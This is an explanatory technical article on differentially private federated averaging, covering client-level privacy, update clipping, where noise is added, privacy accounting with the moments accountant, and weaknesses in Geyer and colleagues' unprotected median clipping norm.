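# Differentially private federated averaging with client-level noise: results on small models and the evidence for larger ones

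## What does it mean to hide a client in federated learning?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold separately, such as the text typed on millions of phones or the patient records of several hundred hospitals. Each party keeps its data, briefly trains a copy of the model on it, and sends back the resulting changes, which a central computer averages into a shared model. In the differentially private version, the central computer also limits how much any one party can contribute and adds random noise, so that someone who inspects the shared model cannot tell with confidence whether a given party took part.

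In *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) tested client-level privacy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and reported little loss of accuracy when enough clients took part. MNIST is an easy task, though, and larger models on harder tasks may lose more accuracy from the same noise.

### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, with phones in mind. What people type in messages makes better training data for a keyboard than Wikipedia does, and it is also the kind of data that people least want to upload. In the usual vocabulary, each participant with its own data is a client and the coordinating computer is the server (Geyer and colleagues call it the curator). A neural network is, for present purposes,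 a long list of numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them. Training runs in rounds:

1. The server picks m clients at random out of K and sends them the current model, w_t.
2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data, taking several steps of gradient descent, the standard procedure that shifts the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the error.
3. The client sends back its update, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received.
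4. The server averages the updates and adds the average to w_t. The result is w_{t+1}, the starting point for the next round.

The original algorithm gives clients with more data more weight in the average, but Geyer and colleagues weight all sampled clients equally. Clients take several local steps per round to reduce communication, since phones have slow and intermittent connections. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline in which clients compute a single gradient per round.

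Averaging separately trained networks does not always produce a useful model. McMahan and colleagues tested this with pairs of digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging relies on this shared starting point, so every client in a round starts from the same w_t.

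Suppose a toy model has one parameter, set at 0.50, and three clients move it to 0.56, 0.47 and 0.53. Their updates are +0.06, −0.03 and +0.03, which average +0.02, so the new value is 0.52.

### What leaks although the data stays on the device

If the first two clients share what they know, they can work out the third client's update. They received the old model, 0.50, and in the next round they receive the new one, 0.52. The three updates average 0.02, so they add up to 0.06. The first two clients' own updates add up to 0.03, so the third client's update was +0.03. They can also confirm that the third client took part, because without it the new model would have been 0.515. They do this without access to the third client's phone, using only their own updates and the models that the protocol sends to every participant.

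Geyer and colleagues call this a differential attack. With thousands of clients and millions of parameters, an attacker will rarely know every other client's update, but it is unwise to base a privacy guarantee on that. Participation itself can be sensitive, for instance when the clients are users of an app for people with a particular illness.

Updates reveal even more to anyone who can see them individually. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model whose inputs are the words of a vocabulary. The gradient is non-zero exactly at the words the user typed, so anyone who reads the update can list them. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a similar case, in which the previous model and one client's gradient are enough to infer a training example. An update never contains more information than the raw data and usually contains much less, which improves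 privacy but does not guarantee it.

A finished model can also leak its training data. NIST, the US standards agency, cites work by Carlini and colleagues, who extracted sensitive data such as social security numbers from trained language models. Training with differential privacy stopped the attack.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a definition that Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith published in 2006 for statistics on confidential databases. It compares two worlds, one in which a unit of data is in the dataset and one in which it is absent, and demands that the published result be nearly as likely in either. Write M for the randomised procedure (here the whole of training, noise included), d and d′ for two adjacent datasets, meaning datasets that differ in one unit, and O for any set of possible outputs. Then M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if,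 for every such pair and every O,

P[M(d) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(d′) ∈ O] + δ.

The two datasets can swap places, so the bound works in both directions. Smaller ε and δ mean stronger privacy.

Values of ε are easy to misread because ε is an exponent. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8, the value that Geyer and colleagues chose. Suppose that without a certain client, one training run in 10,000 would produce a model that completes a sentence with that client's rare diagnosis. Ignoring δ, including the client could raise this to at most 2.7 runs in 10,000 at ε = 1, and to at most 2,981, or about 30%, at ε = 8. Similarly, an observer who starts out 50% confident that the client took part could become at most 73% confident after seeing the model at ε = 1, and at most 99.97% confident at ε = 8.

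These are upper bounds for the worst possible data and the best-informed attacker, and actual attacks generally achieve far less. In Google's practical guide *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) class ε ≤ 1 as strong protection for machine-learning models and ε ≤ 10 as reasonable. They describe the second threshold as widely used but undocumented, and defend it with evidence from deployments and simulated attacks. The case for ε = 8 rests largely on such evidence, because the formula alone guarantees little at that value.

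The other parameter, δ, allows for outcomes in which the factor e^ε fails to hold. It has to be small compared with one divided by the number of protected units, because in the worst case a procedure could expose each unit completely with probability δ. With 10,000 clients and δ = 1/10,000, an average of one client would then lose all protection. Geyer and colleagues therefore require δ to be much smaller than 1/K.

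### One sentence or the whole phone

The definition doesn't specify what a "unit" is, and the choice matters a lot in federated learning. For example, a phone might hold 5,000 typed sentences, forty of which mention its owner's illness.

Under example-level privacy, the unit is one sentence, so the guarantee compares training on all 5,000 sentences with training on 4,999 of them. Removing one mention of the illness leaves thirty-nine, so the model could learn the fact without breaking the guarantee. Under client-level privacy, which many papers call user-level, the unit is everything on the phone. The guarantee then compares training with that phone's data to training without it, which removes all forty mentions.

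McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) chose the client-level definition for this reason in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*. In a next-word model, every typed word is a training example, so a single user can supply many thousands, and a sensitive phrase may recur among them. More recently, *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) warns that example-level privacy may fail to limit leakage when one person's examples depend on each other, and *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), which covers synthetic data, recommends user-level or larger units whenever possible.

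A client is not always a person, however. Someone with two phones counts as two clients and gets only the weaker protection that the definition gives a pair of clients. If the client is a hospital, the guarantee covers the hospital's whole dataset and therefore each patient in it, but a patient with records at two hospitals again gets only the weaker protection. Hiding a client also doesn't prevent the model from learning what is true of clients in general. If most people in a region use a certain expression, the model will learn it, and an observer may guess that a resident uses it whether or not that resident's phone took part in training.

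Training with example-level privacy also gives client-level privacy, but the guarantee weakens as each client contributes more examples. This follows from group privacy, by which a procedure that is (ε, δ)-private for one example is (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ)-private for any k examples together. Ponomareva and colleagues give a mild case in which no user contributes more than 20 examples. Example-level parameters of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ become user-level parameters of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 10¹⁷, which amounts to no formal protection.

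For the phone with 5,000 sentences, a client-level ε of 1 would require training with an example-level ε of 0.0002 and a δ about 13,600 times smaller than the target. Because the required noise is inversely proportional to ε, this would take about 5,000 times as much noise as ε = 1 for a single sentence. McMahan and colleagues faced the same problem with typed text, judged this approach impractical, and built the client-level guarantee directly into training. Federated averaging suits that design because each client sends one update per round, however many sentences went into it, and the server can limit the size of that update and add noise to it.

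### Sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

How much noise hides one client depends on how much one client can change the result. The sensitivity of a calculation f is the largest possible distance between f(d) and f(d′) over all pairs of adjacent datasets, for a list of numbers the ordinary straight-line distance. If a client's contribution has no upper limit, neither has the sensitivity, and no finite amount of noise is enough. Some cap must come first. The Gaussian mechanism then adds to the result random noise from a normal distribution, the bell curve, with a standard deviation σ in proportion to the sensitivity Δ. For a single release with ε below 1, the classical rule is

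σ = Δ × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Suppose 1,000 clients each rate a new keyboard layout from −1 to 1, and the ratings add up to 620. Adding or removing one client changes the sum by at most 1, so Δ = 1. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the rule gives σ ≈ 9.7. The server publishes 620 plus a random number that is usually within about 10 of zero, so the typical error is about 1.6% of the sum.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a particular client, who would have answered 1, took part. Without that client, the published figure would come from a bell curve centred on 619. A published 625 is only about 6% more likely with the client than without. The ratio of the two likelihoods exceeds the permitted e^0.5, about 1.65, only when the published figure lands nearly 4.8 standard deviations or more above the true sum, which happens less than once in a million releases. Adding more Gaussian noise makes such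 results rarer but never impossible, so δ must always be above 0.

With 100 clients and a sum of 62, σ is still 9.7, because it depends on how much one client can change the sum, not on the number of clients. The error is about 16% of the sum. In training, too, the same noise matters less when more clients contribute to a sum.

If adjacent datasets differ by replacing one client with another, rather than by adding or removing one, a rating can change from −1 to 1 and the sensitivity doubles. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore treat a replace-one guarantee as roughly twice as strong at the same ε. Values of ε from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same definition of adjacency.

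Geyer and colleagues invert the rule to give a bound on δ, but they print a factor of 4/5 where the classical rule gives 5/4. The slip makes a single release look slightly safer than it is. It doesn't affect their reported guarantees, because they add up the privacy loss over many rounds by a different method.

### Whom the guarantee protects against

Geyer and colleagues assume a trusted server, which receives every client's update without noise, sums the updates, and then adds noise. The scheme protects each client from the other clients, who receive successive versions of the model during training, and from anyone who later obtains the finished model. Many people could obtain a keyboard model, because it may be installed on hundreds of millions of phones, and an attacker with full control of one phone can read all the parameters.

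Computing something from a differentially private output cannot weaken its guarantee, as long as the computation does not use the data again. So if the noisy sum is differentially private, every model the server builds from it and every prediction those models make are also differentially private, without any further noise.

The guarantee does not cover an operator who reads the updates as they arrive, an intruder on the server, or an eavesdropper on an unencrypted connection. Two other arrangements reduce the need for trust. In local differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to hide its data before sending anything, which usually reduces accuracy severely. In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a little noise, and a cryptographic protocol or secure hardware shows the server only the total. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, this reduces the noise each client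 adds by a factor of √n for n clients, so with 10,000 clients in the sum, each adds about a hundredth of the noise that the local approach requires. Geyer and colleagues used the simpler arrangement, in which the server adds noise once per round for all clients and every client has to trust it.

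## How do clipping, random sampling and noise change federated averaging?

The private version of federated averaging changes how the server chooses clients and combines their updates, but not how clients train locally. Geyer and colleagues published one such algorithm. At about the same time, McMahan and colleagues published a very similar one for next-word models and called it DP-FedAvg, which became the usual name.

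### One round, step by step

The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so the update (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5. Write S for the clipping norm, the greatest length that the server allows, and z for the noise multiplier, which Geyer and colleagues call σ. One round of their algorithm runs as follows:

1. The server draws m of the K clients at random and sends them the current model, w_t.
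2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and returns its update, Δw^k, together with the update's length, ‖Δw^k‖.
3. The server takes the median of the m lengths as S. It shrinks every longer update to length S and leaves the others as they are. This is clipping.
4. The server adds up the clipped updates. To each parameter of the sum it adds a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation zS.
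5. It divides the result by m and adds it to w_t, which gives the next model.

In one line:

w_{t+1} = w_t + (1/m) × [ Σ_k Δw^k / max(1, ‖Δw^k‖/S) + N(0, z²S²) ]

The sum runs over the sampled clients. The divisor is 1 for an update no longer than S, so the update doesn't change. If an update is three times as long as S, the divisor is 3, so every entry shrinks to a third of its size and the update keeps its direction.

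Clipping ensures that one client can change the sum by at most S, however unusual its data, and the noise is scaled to S. Random sampling adds protection, but only against observers who don't know which clients took part in a given round. If the server samples 1% of clients, any one client is absent from about 99 rounds in 100. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021) point out in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* that the server knows which clients it contacted, while the analysts who asked for the model need not know.

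Taking several local steps per round saves communication. McMahan and colleagues note that it also produces larger updates, which withstand noise better, and that using fewer rounds can reduce the privacy loss.

### A round with four clients

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server samples four clients. Their updates have lengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, so the median length is 1.5.

| Client | Update | Length | Update after clipping at 1.5 |
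|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | (0.9, 1.2) |
| 4 | (0, −4) | 4 | (0, −1.5) |
| Average | (0.525, −0.3) | | (0.45, 0.225) |

Ordinary federated averaging would lower the second parameter by 0.3, but with clipping the server raises it by 0.225. Three clients' updates raise this parameter a little and the fourth's lowers it a lot, and clipping removes most of that large change. This may be an improvement if the fourth client's data are corrupt, but if the data come from a small group of people who write differently from everyone else, the model learns less from that group.

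With z = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 for each parameter of the sum and 1.5/4 = 0.375 for each parameter of the average. That is larger than the 0.225 by which the clipped average raises the second parameter, and in more than a quarter of such rounds the noise would make the parameter fall instead. With 400 clients, a hundred of each kind, the clipped average is still (0.45, 0.225), but the standard deviation of its noise falls to 1.5/400 = 0.00375. The second parameter still moves in the wrong direction, because adding clients reduces the noise but not the bias from clipping.

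### The noise in the average

Dividing a random number by m divides its standard deviation by m, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of

zS/m

for each parameter. Geyer and colleagues' update formula implies the same, but their discussion gives the variance of this noise as S²σ²/m, where the formula gives S²σ²/m². For the 400 clients above, the misprinted version would mean a standard deviation of 0.075, twenty times too large.

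The slip affects their advice on choosing m and σ. They measure distortion by σ²/m and observe that, at a fixed ratio, the privacy loss is smaller when σ and m are both small. Suppose the server goes from 400 clients and σ = 2 to 100 clients and σ = 1. The ratio is 0.01 in both cases, but the noise in the average doubles, from 0.005S to 0.01S. Smaller rounds therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, which they don't account for, although the loss may be slight early in training, when updates are large.

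For McMahan and colleagues' next-word model, setting S = 20 and z = 1 with an average of 100 clients per round gives noise of 20/100 = 0.2 per parameter, which destroyed the model's accuracy. The model tolerated noise of about 0.012. To reach that level at z = 1, they lowered S to 15 and raised the average number of clients per round to 1,250.

### Choosing the clipping norm

Raising S distorts the average less, but the variance of the noise grows with S². *On the Convergence of Differentially Private Federated Learning on Non-Lipschitz Objectives* (Das, Hashemi and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. For the four updates above, the best S depends on the number of clients. The noise columns assume z = 1, and the 400 clients are again 100 of each kind.

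| S | Clipped average | Distance from true average | Noise per parameter, 4 clients | Noise per parameter, 400 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.225, 0.175) | 0.56 | 0.125 | 0.00125 |
| 1.5 | (0.45, 0.225) | 0.53 | 0.375 | 0.00375 |
| 3 | (0.525, −0.05) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | (0.525, −0.3) | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |

With four clients, the clipping limit that avoids all distortion leads to noise larger than any entry of the average. With 400 clients, the same limit leads to noise of only 0.01 per parameter and is clearly the best of the four limits. A larger round therefore reduces the noise at a given S and allows a higher S, which reduces the clipping bias.

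Nobody knows the lengths of the updates in advance. Geyer and colleagues set S to the median length, recomputed in every round, which leaks a little information that they do not count towards the privacy loss. McMahan and colleagues fix S beforehand and tune it like any other training setting. In their tests, the model learned at about the same speed with any S from 10 to 20. The best value fell during training. Early on, an S of 10 to 12.6 worked well, but after 4,885 rounds it was better to switch to 7.9 and reduce the noise in proportion. Reducing the noise in proportion keeps z, and therefore the privacy loss per round, unchanged.

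Later methods adjust the clipping limit S automatically and account for the privacy loss this causes. In *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping* (2019), each client sends its update with one extra bit that records whether the update was within the limit. The server adds noise to the count of these bits and then moves the limit towards a chosen quantile of the update sizes. If the target is the median and about 70% of updates were within the limit, the server lowers it. *DP-LAC* (2026), a method for fine-tuning language models, instead uses part of its privacy budget in the first round to choose a starting limit. Each client reports, with noise, which of a few candidate limits suits it best, and the server starts from the most common answer. After that, the limit can only stay the same or shrink.

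Das and colleagues propose replacing clipping with normalisation, which scales every update to length S, lengthening the short ones. The sensitivity and noise stay the same, but the total signal is larger. In the example with S = 1.5, the average becomes (0.675, 0.525). Both entries are larger relative to the noise than in the clipped average, but the result is further from the true average of (0.525, −0.3). Their theory accordingly favours normalisation when the model starts far from a good solution and the clients' data don't differ too much. In their tests at ε = 5 on three image datasets, normalisation improved accuracy by roughly 1.5% to 3%.

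### Where the bias comes from

Clipping can change the direction of the average when it shrinks updates by different factors. In the example, the factors are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.375, and the average reverses direction. If the factors were equal, the average would keep its direction and only get shorter. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound on how fast DP-FedAvg learns, in which the clipping error depends on how much these factors vary. The error has two parts. One comes from the random batches a client trains on, and it disappears if the client uses all its data at every step. The other comes from differences between clients and remains even then. This second part can be large when the data are non-IID, meaning that their distribution differs from client to client. Its size also depends on the network, since some architectures produce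 updates of similar length.

Clipping each example's gradient, as some example-level schemes do, can also change the direction of the aggregate, because clients clip without knowing the overall gradient (*Tackling Privacy Heterogeneity in Differentially Private Federated Learning*, 2026).

The bias from clipping isn't always harmful, because federated averaging without clipping has a bias of its own. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one parameter x and three clients, whose errors are ½(x − 4)², ½(2x − 1)² and ½(6x + 1)². The total error is lowest at x = 0. If each client takes a single step per round, training without clipping reaches 0, and clipping at 1 moves the solution to 0.5. If each client instead trains until its own error is lowest, the local models reach 4, 0.5 and −1/6, and the server averages them to 1.44. That average ignores how steeply each client's error rises. Clipping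 at 1 limits the first client's update, and the model settles at 0.67, which is closer to the optimum.

### Why clip updates rather than models?

Some earlier schemes limited the length of each client's whole model instead of the length of its update. One disadvantage is that a trained model is usually much longer than its change in one round, so this approach needs a higher limit and therefore more noise.

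Zhang and colleagues show that model clipping can also put the best solution permanently out of reach. Suppose three clients train one parameter x, and client i's error is ½(x − b_i)², so each client wants x to equal its own target b_i. Let the targets be −0.5, −0.5 and 10. The total error is lowest at their mean, x = 3. If the server clips every model at length 1, no client can send a number above 1, and the average can never exceed 1. Where it settles depends on the local training:

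- If local training moves x a tenth of the way to each client's target, the model settles at 0.75.
- If local training moves x halfway, it settles at 0.25.

Taking smaller steps brings the model closer to 1 but never to 3.

If the updates are clipped at 1 instead, the result depends on how far local training goes. When it covers a tenth of the distance, the updates at x = 3 are −0.35, −0.35 and +0.7. All are within the limit and sum to zero, so the model correctly settles at 3. When it covers half the distance, the third client's update exceeds the limit and the model settles at 0.5. Update clipping can therefore fail too, but shorter local steps fix it. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for linear regression, any clipping norm has a step size and a number of local steps with which update clipping reaches the optimum. With model clipping, the only remedy is to raise the limit, which also raises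 the noise.

### DP-FedAvg with Poisson sampling

McMahan and colleagues differ from Geyer and colleagues in how they sample, divide and clip.

Under Poisson sampling, the server includes each client independently with probability q, so the number of clients varies from round to round. With 763,430 users and an expected 100 per round, the actual number is usually between 80 and 120. Geyer and colleagues always draw exactly m clients, although their privacy accountant assumes that each client is included independently.

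When the number of clients varies, dividing by the actual number would let one extra client change both the sum and the divisor, and therefore every other client's share. McMahan and colleagues compare two estimators of the average and allow clients to have different weights. Client k has weight w_k, between 0 and 1, which grows with its number of examples up to a cap, and W is the total weight of all clients.

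The fixed-denominator estimator divides by qW, the expected total client weight in a round, regardless of which clients take part. One client can therefore change the result by at most S/(qW). The estimate is right on average, but if 120 clients take part when the server expected 100, the step is 20% too long.

The clipped-denominator estimator divides by the actual weight of the sampled clients, or by a minimum, qW_min, if the actual weight is lower. This gives the exact average in most rounds, but its sensitivity is 2S/(qW_min), because an extra client can shift the average by S/(qW_min) through the sum and by the same amount through the divisor. With equal weights, an expected 100 clients and a minimum of 80, the sensitivity is 0.025S, compared with 0.01S for the fixed denominator, so the clipped denominator needs 2.5 times as much noise.

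In tests without noise, neither Poisson sampling nor the choice of estimator notably changed how fast the model learned, so McMahan and colleagues kept the fixed denominator, qW, which needs less noise. When all clients have weight 1, qW equals the expected number of clients, m = qK, and the noise in the average has standard deviation zS/m.

The two algorithms also clip in different places. In Geyer and colleagues' algorithm, the server receives the full updates and clips them once it knows the median. In DP-FedAvg, the server sends S in advance, and each client clips to it after every local step, so its model stays within S of its starting point.

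Some layers of a neural network change far more than others in a round. Flat clipping scales the whole update by one factor, so one layer with a very large change causes all the others to shrink too. Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own limit. If each limit is S divided by the square root of the number of layers, the norm of the whole update still cannot exceed S, so the required noise is the same.

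If the two parameters in the four-client example are separate layers and S = 1.5, per-layer clipping limits each to about 1.06. Client 3's update of (1.2, 1.6) becomes (1.06, 1.06), compared with (0.9, 1.2) under flat clipping. Client 4's update of (0, −4) becomes (0, −1.06) instead of (0, −1.5). Per-layer clipping can therefore change an update's direction, and it leaves part of the overall limit unused when a client's change is concentrated in one layer. McMahan and colleagues tried both methods on a network with 11 such groups of parameters. For S between 10 and 20, the network learned about as fast with either method as without clipping.

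### Three places to add the noise

The privacy guarantee requires noise with standard deviation zS in the sum, whoever adds it. The choice decides whom the clients have to trust, and Geyer and colleagues rely on the server. For m = 400, S = 1.5 and z = 1, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Who adds the noise | Noise each client adds per parameter | Noise in the average | What the server sees |
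|---|---|---|---|
| The server | none | 0.00375 | every update, without noise |
| The clients, in shares | 0.075 | 0.00375 | only the noisy total |
| Each client, in full | 1.5 | 0.075 | every update, with full noise |

Clients can divide the noise among themselves, because the variances of independent random numbers add up. If each of the m clients adds noise with standard deviation zS/√m, the noise in the sum has standard deviation exactly zS. One client's noise, with a standard deviation of 0.075, hides very little of an update that can be up to 1.5 long, so the server must not see any single update. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, prevents this by having the clients add random masks that cancel out in the total. Suppose three clients hold the numbers 5, 2 and 9, count modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits), and add the masks 37, 81 and 82, which sum to 200, or 0 modulo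 100. The server receives 42, 83 and 91. Each number looks random, but they sum to 216, or 16 modulo 100, which is the true total.

The protocol works on whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates and draw whole-number noise. Kairouz and colleagues showed how to do this while keeping the privacy guarantee. Each client clips its update, applies a random rotation that spreads large entries over many parameters, rounds at random (42.3 becomes 43 with 30% probability and 42 otherwise) and adds its share of the noise. Coarse rounding adds error, while fine rounding produces larger numbers whose total may exceed the modulus and wrap around, so accuracy depends on the number of bits per parameter. With fewer than 16 bits, they essentially matched the accuracy of server-side noise. If some clients drop out, their noise is missing and the guarantee weakens gradually. Losing a tenth of the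 shares lowers the total noise by about 5%.

Hartmann and Kairouz (2023), in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*, report that Google used this method for an Android feature that predicts which text a user wants to select. The noise more than halved the models' measured memorisation of training data, though the formal ε was in the hundreds. The guarantee holds against a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn from what it receives. A malicious server could defeat it by tampering with the exchange of cryptographic keys or by adding enough fake clients that contribute no noise.

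Under local differential privacy, each client adds the full amount of noise, so the noise in the average is zS/√m instead of zS/m, or twenty times as much with 400 clients. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) describes the same gap in terms of ε. Noise that gives each of n participants a local ε gives about ε/√n when a trusted party releases only the combined result. A small ε can therefore reflect more trust in the server and no extra noise. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes user-level local noise as currently impractical for training across many devices.

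Google has since returned to server-side noise, with safeguards against the server's operator. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and sealed sections of the server's processors, where the operator cannot read the data, do all the training, clipping and noising. Only programs on a public list that Google fixes before the upload can obtain the decryption keys, so outsiders can check that the programs add the noise. Unlike in the original idea of federated learning, the data leave the phone, and the protection depends on hardware with known security weaknesses.

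Because the program has all the uploads before training starts, it can also spread each phone's contributions evenly across rounds. For an English keyboard model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones per round, this cut the maximum number of rounds any phone joined from eight to three. The same guarantee then required a noise multiplier of 5.16 instead of 9.54. Unlike Geyer and colleagues, Google correlates the noise between rounds and does not count random sampling toward the privacy guarantee, because the operator can still see which encrypted uploads enter each round. The largest model that Daly and colleagues have trained this way has 10 million parameters.

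## How is the privacy loss counted, and does the stated guarantee hold?

The server sends a new model after every round, so an attacker may see hundreds or thousands of noisy averages. A guarantee for the finished model has to cover all of them together. Geyer and colleagues fixed ε at 8, used a calculation called a privacy accountant to find δ after each round, and stopped training when δ reached a preset limit. Their guarantee holds only if this calculation is correct and the training meets the conditions it relies on.

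### Why each round costs privacy

If a server published the same sum 100 times with fresh noise each time, an attacker could average the copies and reduce the noise tenfold. In training, the sums differ from round to round, but evidence about a client accumulates similarly.

The privacy loss of an output o measures this evidence. It is the logarithm of how much likelier o is with the client than without:

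loss(o) = ln( P[M(d) = o] / P[M(d′) = o] )

Privacy losses from successive rounds add up. (ε, δ)-differential privacy roughly means that the total exceeds ε with probability at most δ. In a round that includes every client, the loss for a client whose update has the maximum length S follows a normal distribution with mean 1/(2z²) and standard deviation 1/z. At z = 10, the mean is 0.005 and the standard deviation is 0.1. Over 100 such rounds, the mean grows to 0.5 but the standard deviation grows only to 1, because high losses in some rounds offset low or negative ones in others.

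The simplest composition theorem adds up the ε values of all the rounds, ignoring that privacy losses in different rounds can partly offset each other. The strong composition theorem takes this into account, so ε grows roughly in proportion to √T over T rounds, as long as each round's ε is small.

### What random sampling saves

Random sampling hides which rounds a client joined, and this lowers the privacy loss. Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan (2018), in *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant*, state the standard result, called privacy amplification. If a round is (ε, δ)-private for the clients in it, and the server samples a fraction q of all clients, the round is (ε′, qδ)-private for everyone, with

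ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

When q = 1%, sampling reduces an ε of 1 to 0.017 but an ε of 8 only to 3.4. Sampling therefore works best when each round has enough noise to keep ε small before sampling is counted.

### The moments accountant

Before 2016, the usual approach was to apply amplification to each round and then strong composition to all rounds. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, replaced it with a calculation designed for Gaussian noise with random sampling. They protected single examples, but the mathematics is the same for clients. It has three steps:

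1. For each round and for a range of positive numbers λ, the accountant computes the log moment α(λ) = ln E[e^(λ × loss)]. Large values of λ give more weight to rare, high losses.
2. It adds up α(λ) over all rounds, separately for each λ. The rounds need not be alike, so the server may change m or z during training.
3. It converts the totals into a guarantee with δ = min over λ of exp(α(λ) − λε).

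For q = 0.01, z = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 rounds, strong composition gives ε = 9.34 and the moments accountant gives 1.26. After 40,000 rounds, the values are 24.22 and 2.55. The accountant's ε roughly doubles when the number of rounds quadruples, which is consistent with the square-root rule.

### The leading-order rule and its limits

When q is small, one round's log moment is at most about q²λ²/z². Without sampling it would be about λ²/(2z²), so sampling 1% of clients reduces the bound by a factor of about 5,000. Over T rounds, step 3 becomes δ = exp(Tq²λ²/z² − λε). The best choice is λ = εz²/(2Tq²), which gives

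ε ≈ 2q√(T ln(1/δ)) / z.

For the example above, the rule gives ε = 1.7, while the accountant gives 1.26. The constant 2 is conservative. The rule is useful mainly for showing that ε is proportional to the sampling rate and the square root of the number of rounds, and inversely proportional to z.

Abadi and colleagues prove the rule only for ε below some constant times q²T, and it fails when sampling is very sparse or rounds are few, because the best λ is then large. Wang and colleagues show that sampling stops helping beyond a certain order α = λ + 1. For Gaussian noise, this happens where qα·e^(α/(2z²)) is about 1. Below that order, the moments shrink in proportion to q², and above it they quickly rise to their values without sampling.

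McMahan and colleagues computed ε for different numbers of clients and rounds with the moments accountant, setting δ = 1/K^1.1, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a million clients. These are some of their results:

| Clients K | Clients per round m | z | ε after 1 round | ε after 10,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.18 | 7.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.17 | 1.39 | 8.13 |
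| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.73 | 8.49 | 187.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

With a million clients, z = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the accountant gives ε = 1.39 when 1,000 clients are sampled per round and 8.49 when 10,000 are. The leading-order rule gives 0.78 and 7.8. With 1,000 clients, the rule gives little more than half the accountant's value because the best order would be about 40, far above the order of about 9 where the rule stops being accurate. With 10,000 clients, the best order is about 5, just below the corresponding limit of about 6, so the rule is nearly right.

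The table also shows what more clients can buy. The noise in the average has standard deviation s = zS/m. Substituting q = m/K and z = sm/S into the rule cancels m and leaves

ε ≈ 2S√(T ln(1/δ)) / (sK).

If a model can tolerate noise s, having ten times as many clients in total reduces ε to roughly a tenth, within the limits of the rule. Sampling more clients per round does not change ε at the same s, because z has to rise in proportion to the number sampled.

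The table overstates the loss, especially after few rounds. For a single round with m = 1,000 and z = 1, it gives ε = 1.17, but applying amplification directly gives about 0.03. Wang and colleagues found the same weakness and showed that it comes from using moments rather than from a loose bound. Later accountants track the whole distribution of the privacy loss numerically. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) used one in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, with the same q = 0.001 and 10,000 rounds as the table's 1.39 entry. Even with less noise (z = 0.8), they obtained ε = 0.96 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 1.19 at δ = 10⁻⁷. The 1.39 is therefore a valid upper bound, and the true value is below 1.19.

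### The unprotected median

Geyer and colleagues only partly met the accountant's conditions. For example, they add no noise to the median that they use as the clipping norm S. They acknowledge that this, strictly speaking, violates privacy, but consider the leak small.

The proof behind the accountant requires noise whose size doesn't depend on the clients' data. Here the noise has standard deviation zS, where S is the median update length, so anyone who can estimate the noise level can also estimate the median. In the four-client example, with lengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 4, the median is 1.5. Without the fourth client it is 1, and the standard deviation of the noise falls by a third. Changing S also changes how much the server shrinks the other clients' long updates, so one client can shift the sum by more than S.

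When many clients send updates of similar length, one client barely moves the median S. But an attacker who knows the other updates can measure the noise level very precisely in a large model, because every parameter gives a separate sample of the noise. If one client changes S by a fraction r, the change in noise level alone adds a privacy loss of about d·r² for d parameters. With a million parameters, a 0.1% change in S adds a loss of about 1 in each round the client takes part in. The loss is much larger in the worst case. If 50 sampled updates have length 1 and 50 have length 10, the length of one more update determines whether S is 1, 10 or something in between. Differential privacy has to cover this case too, so the formal guarantee of ε = 8 fails, even if the leak is slight on ordinary data.

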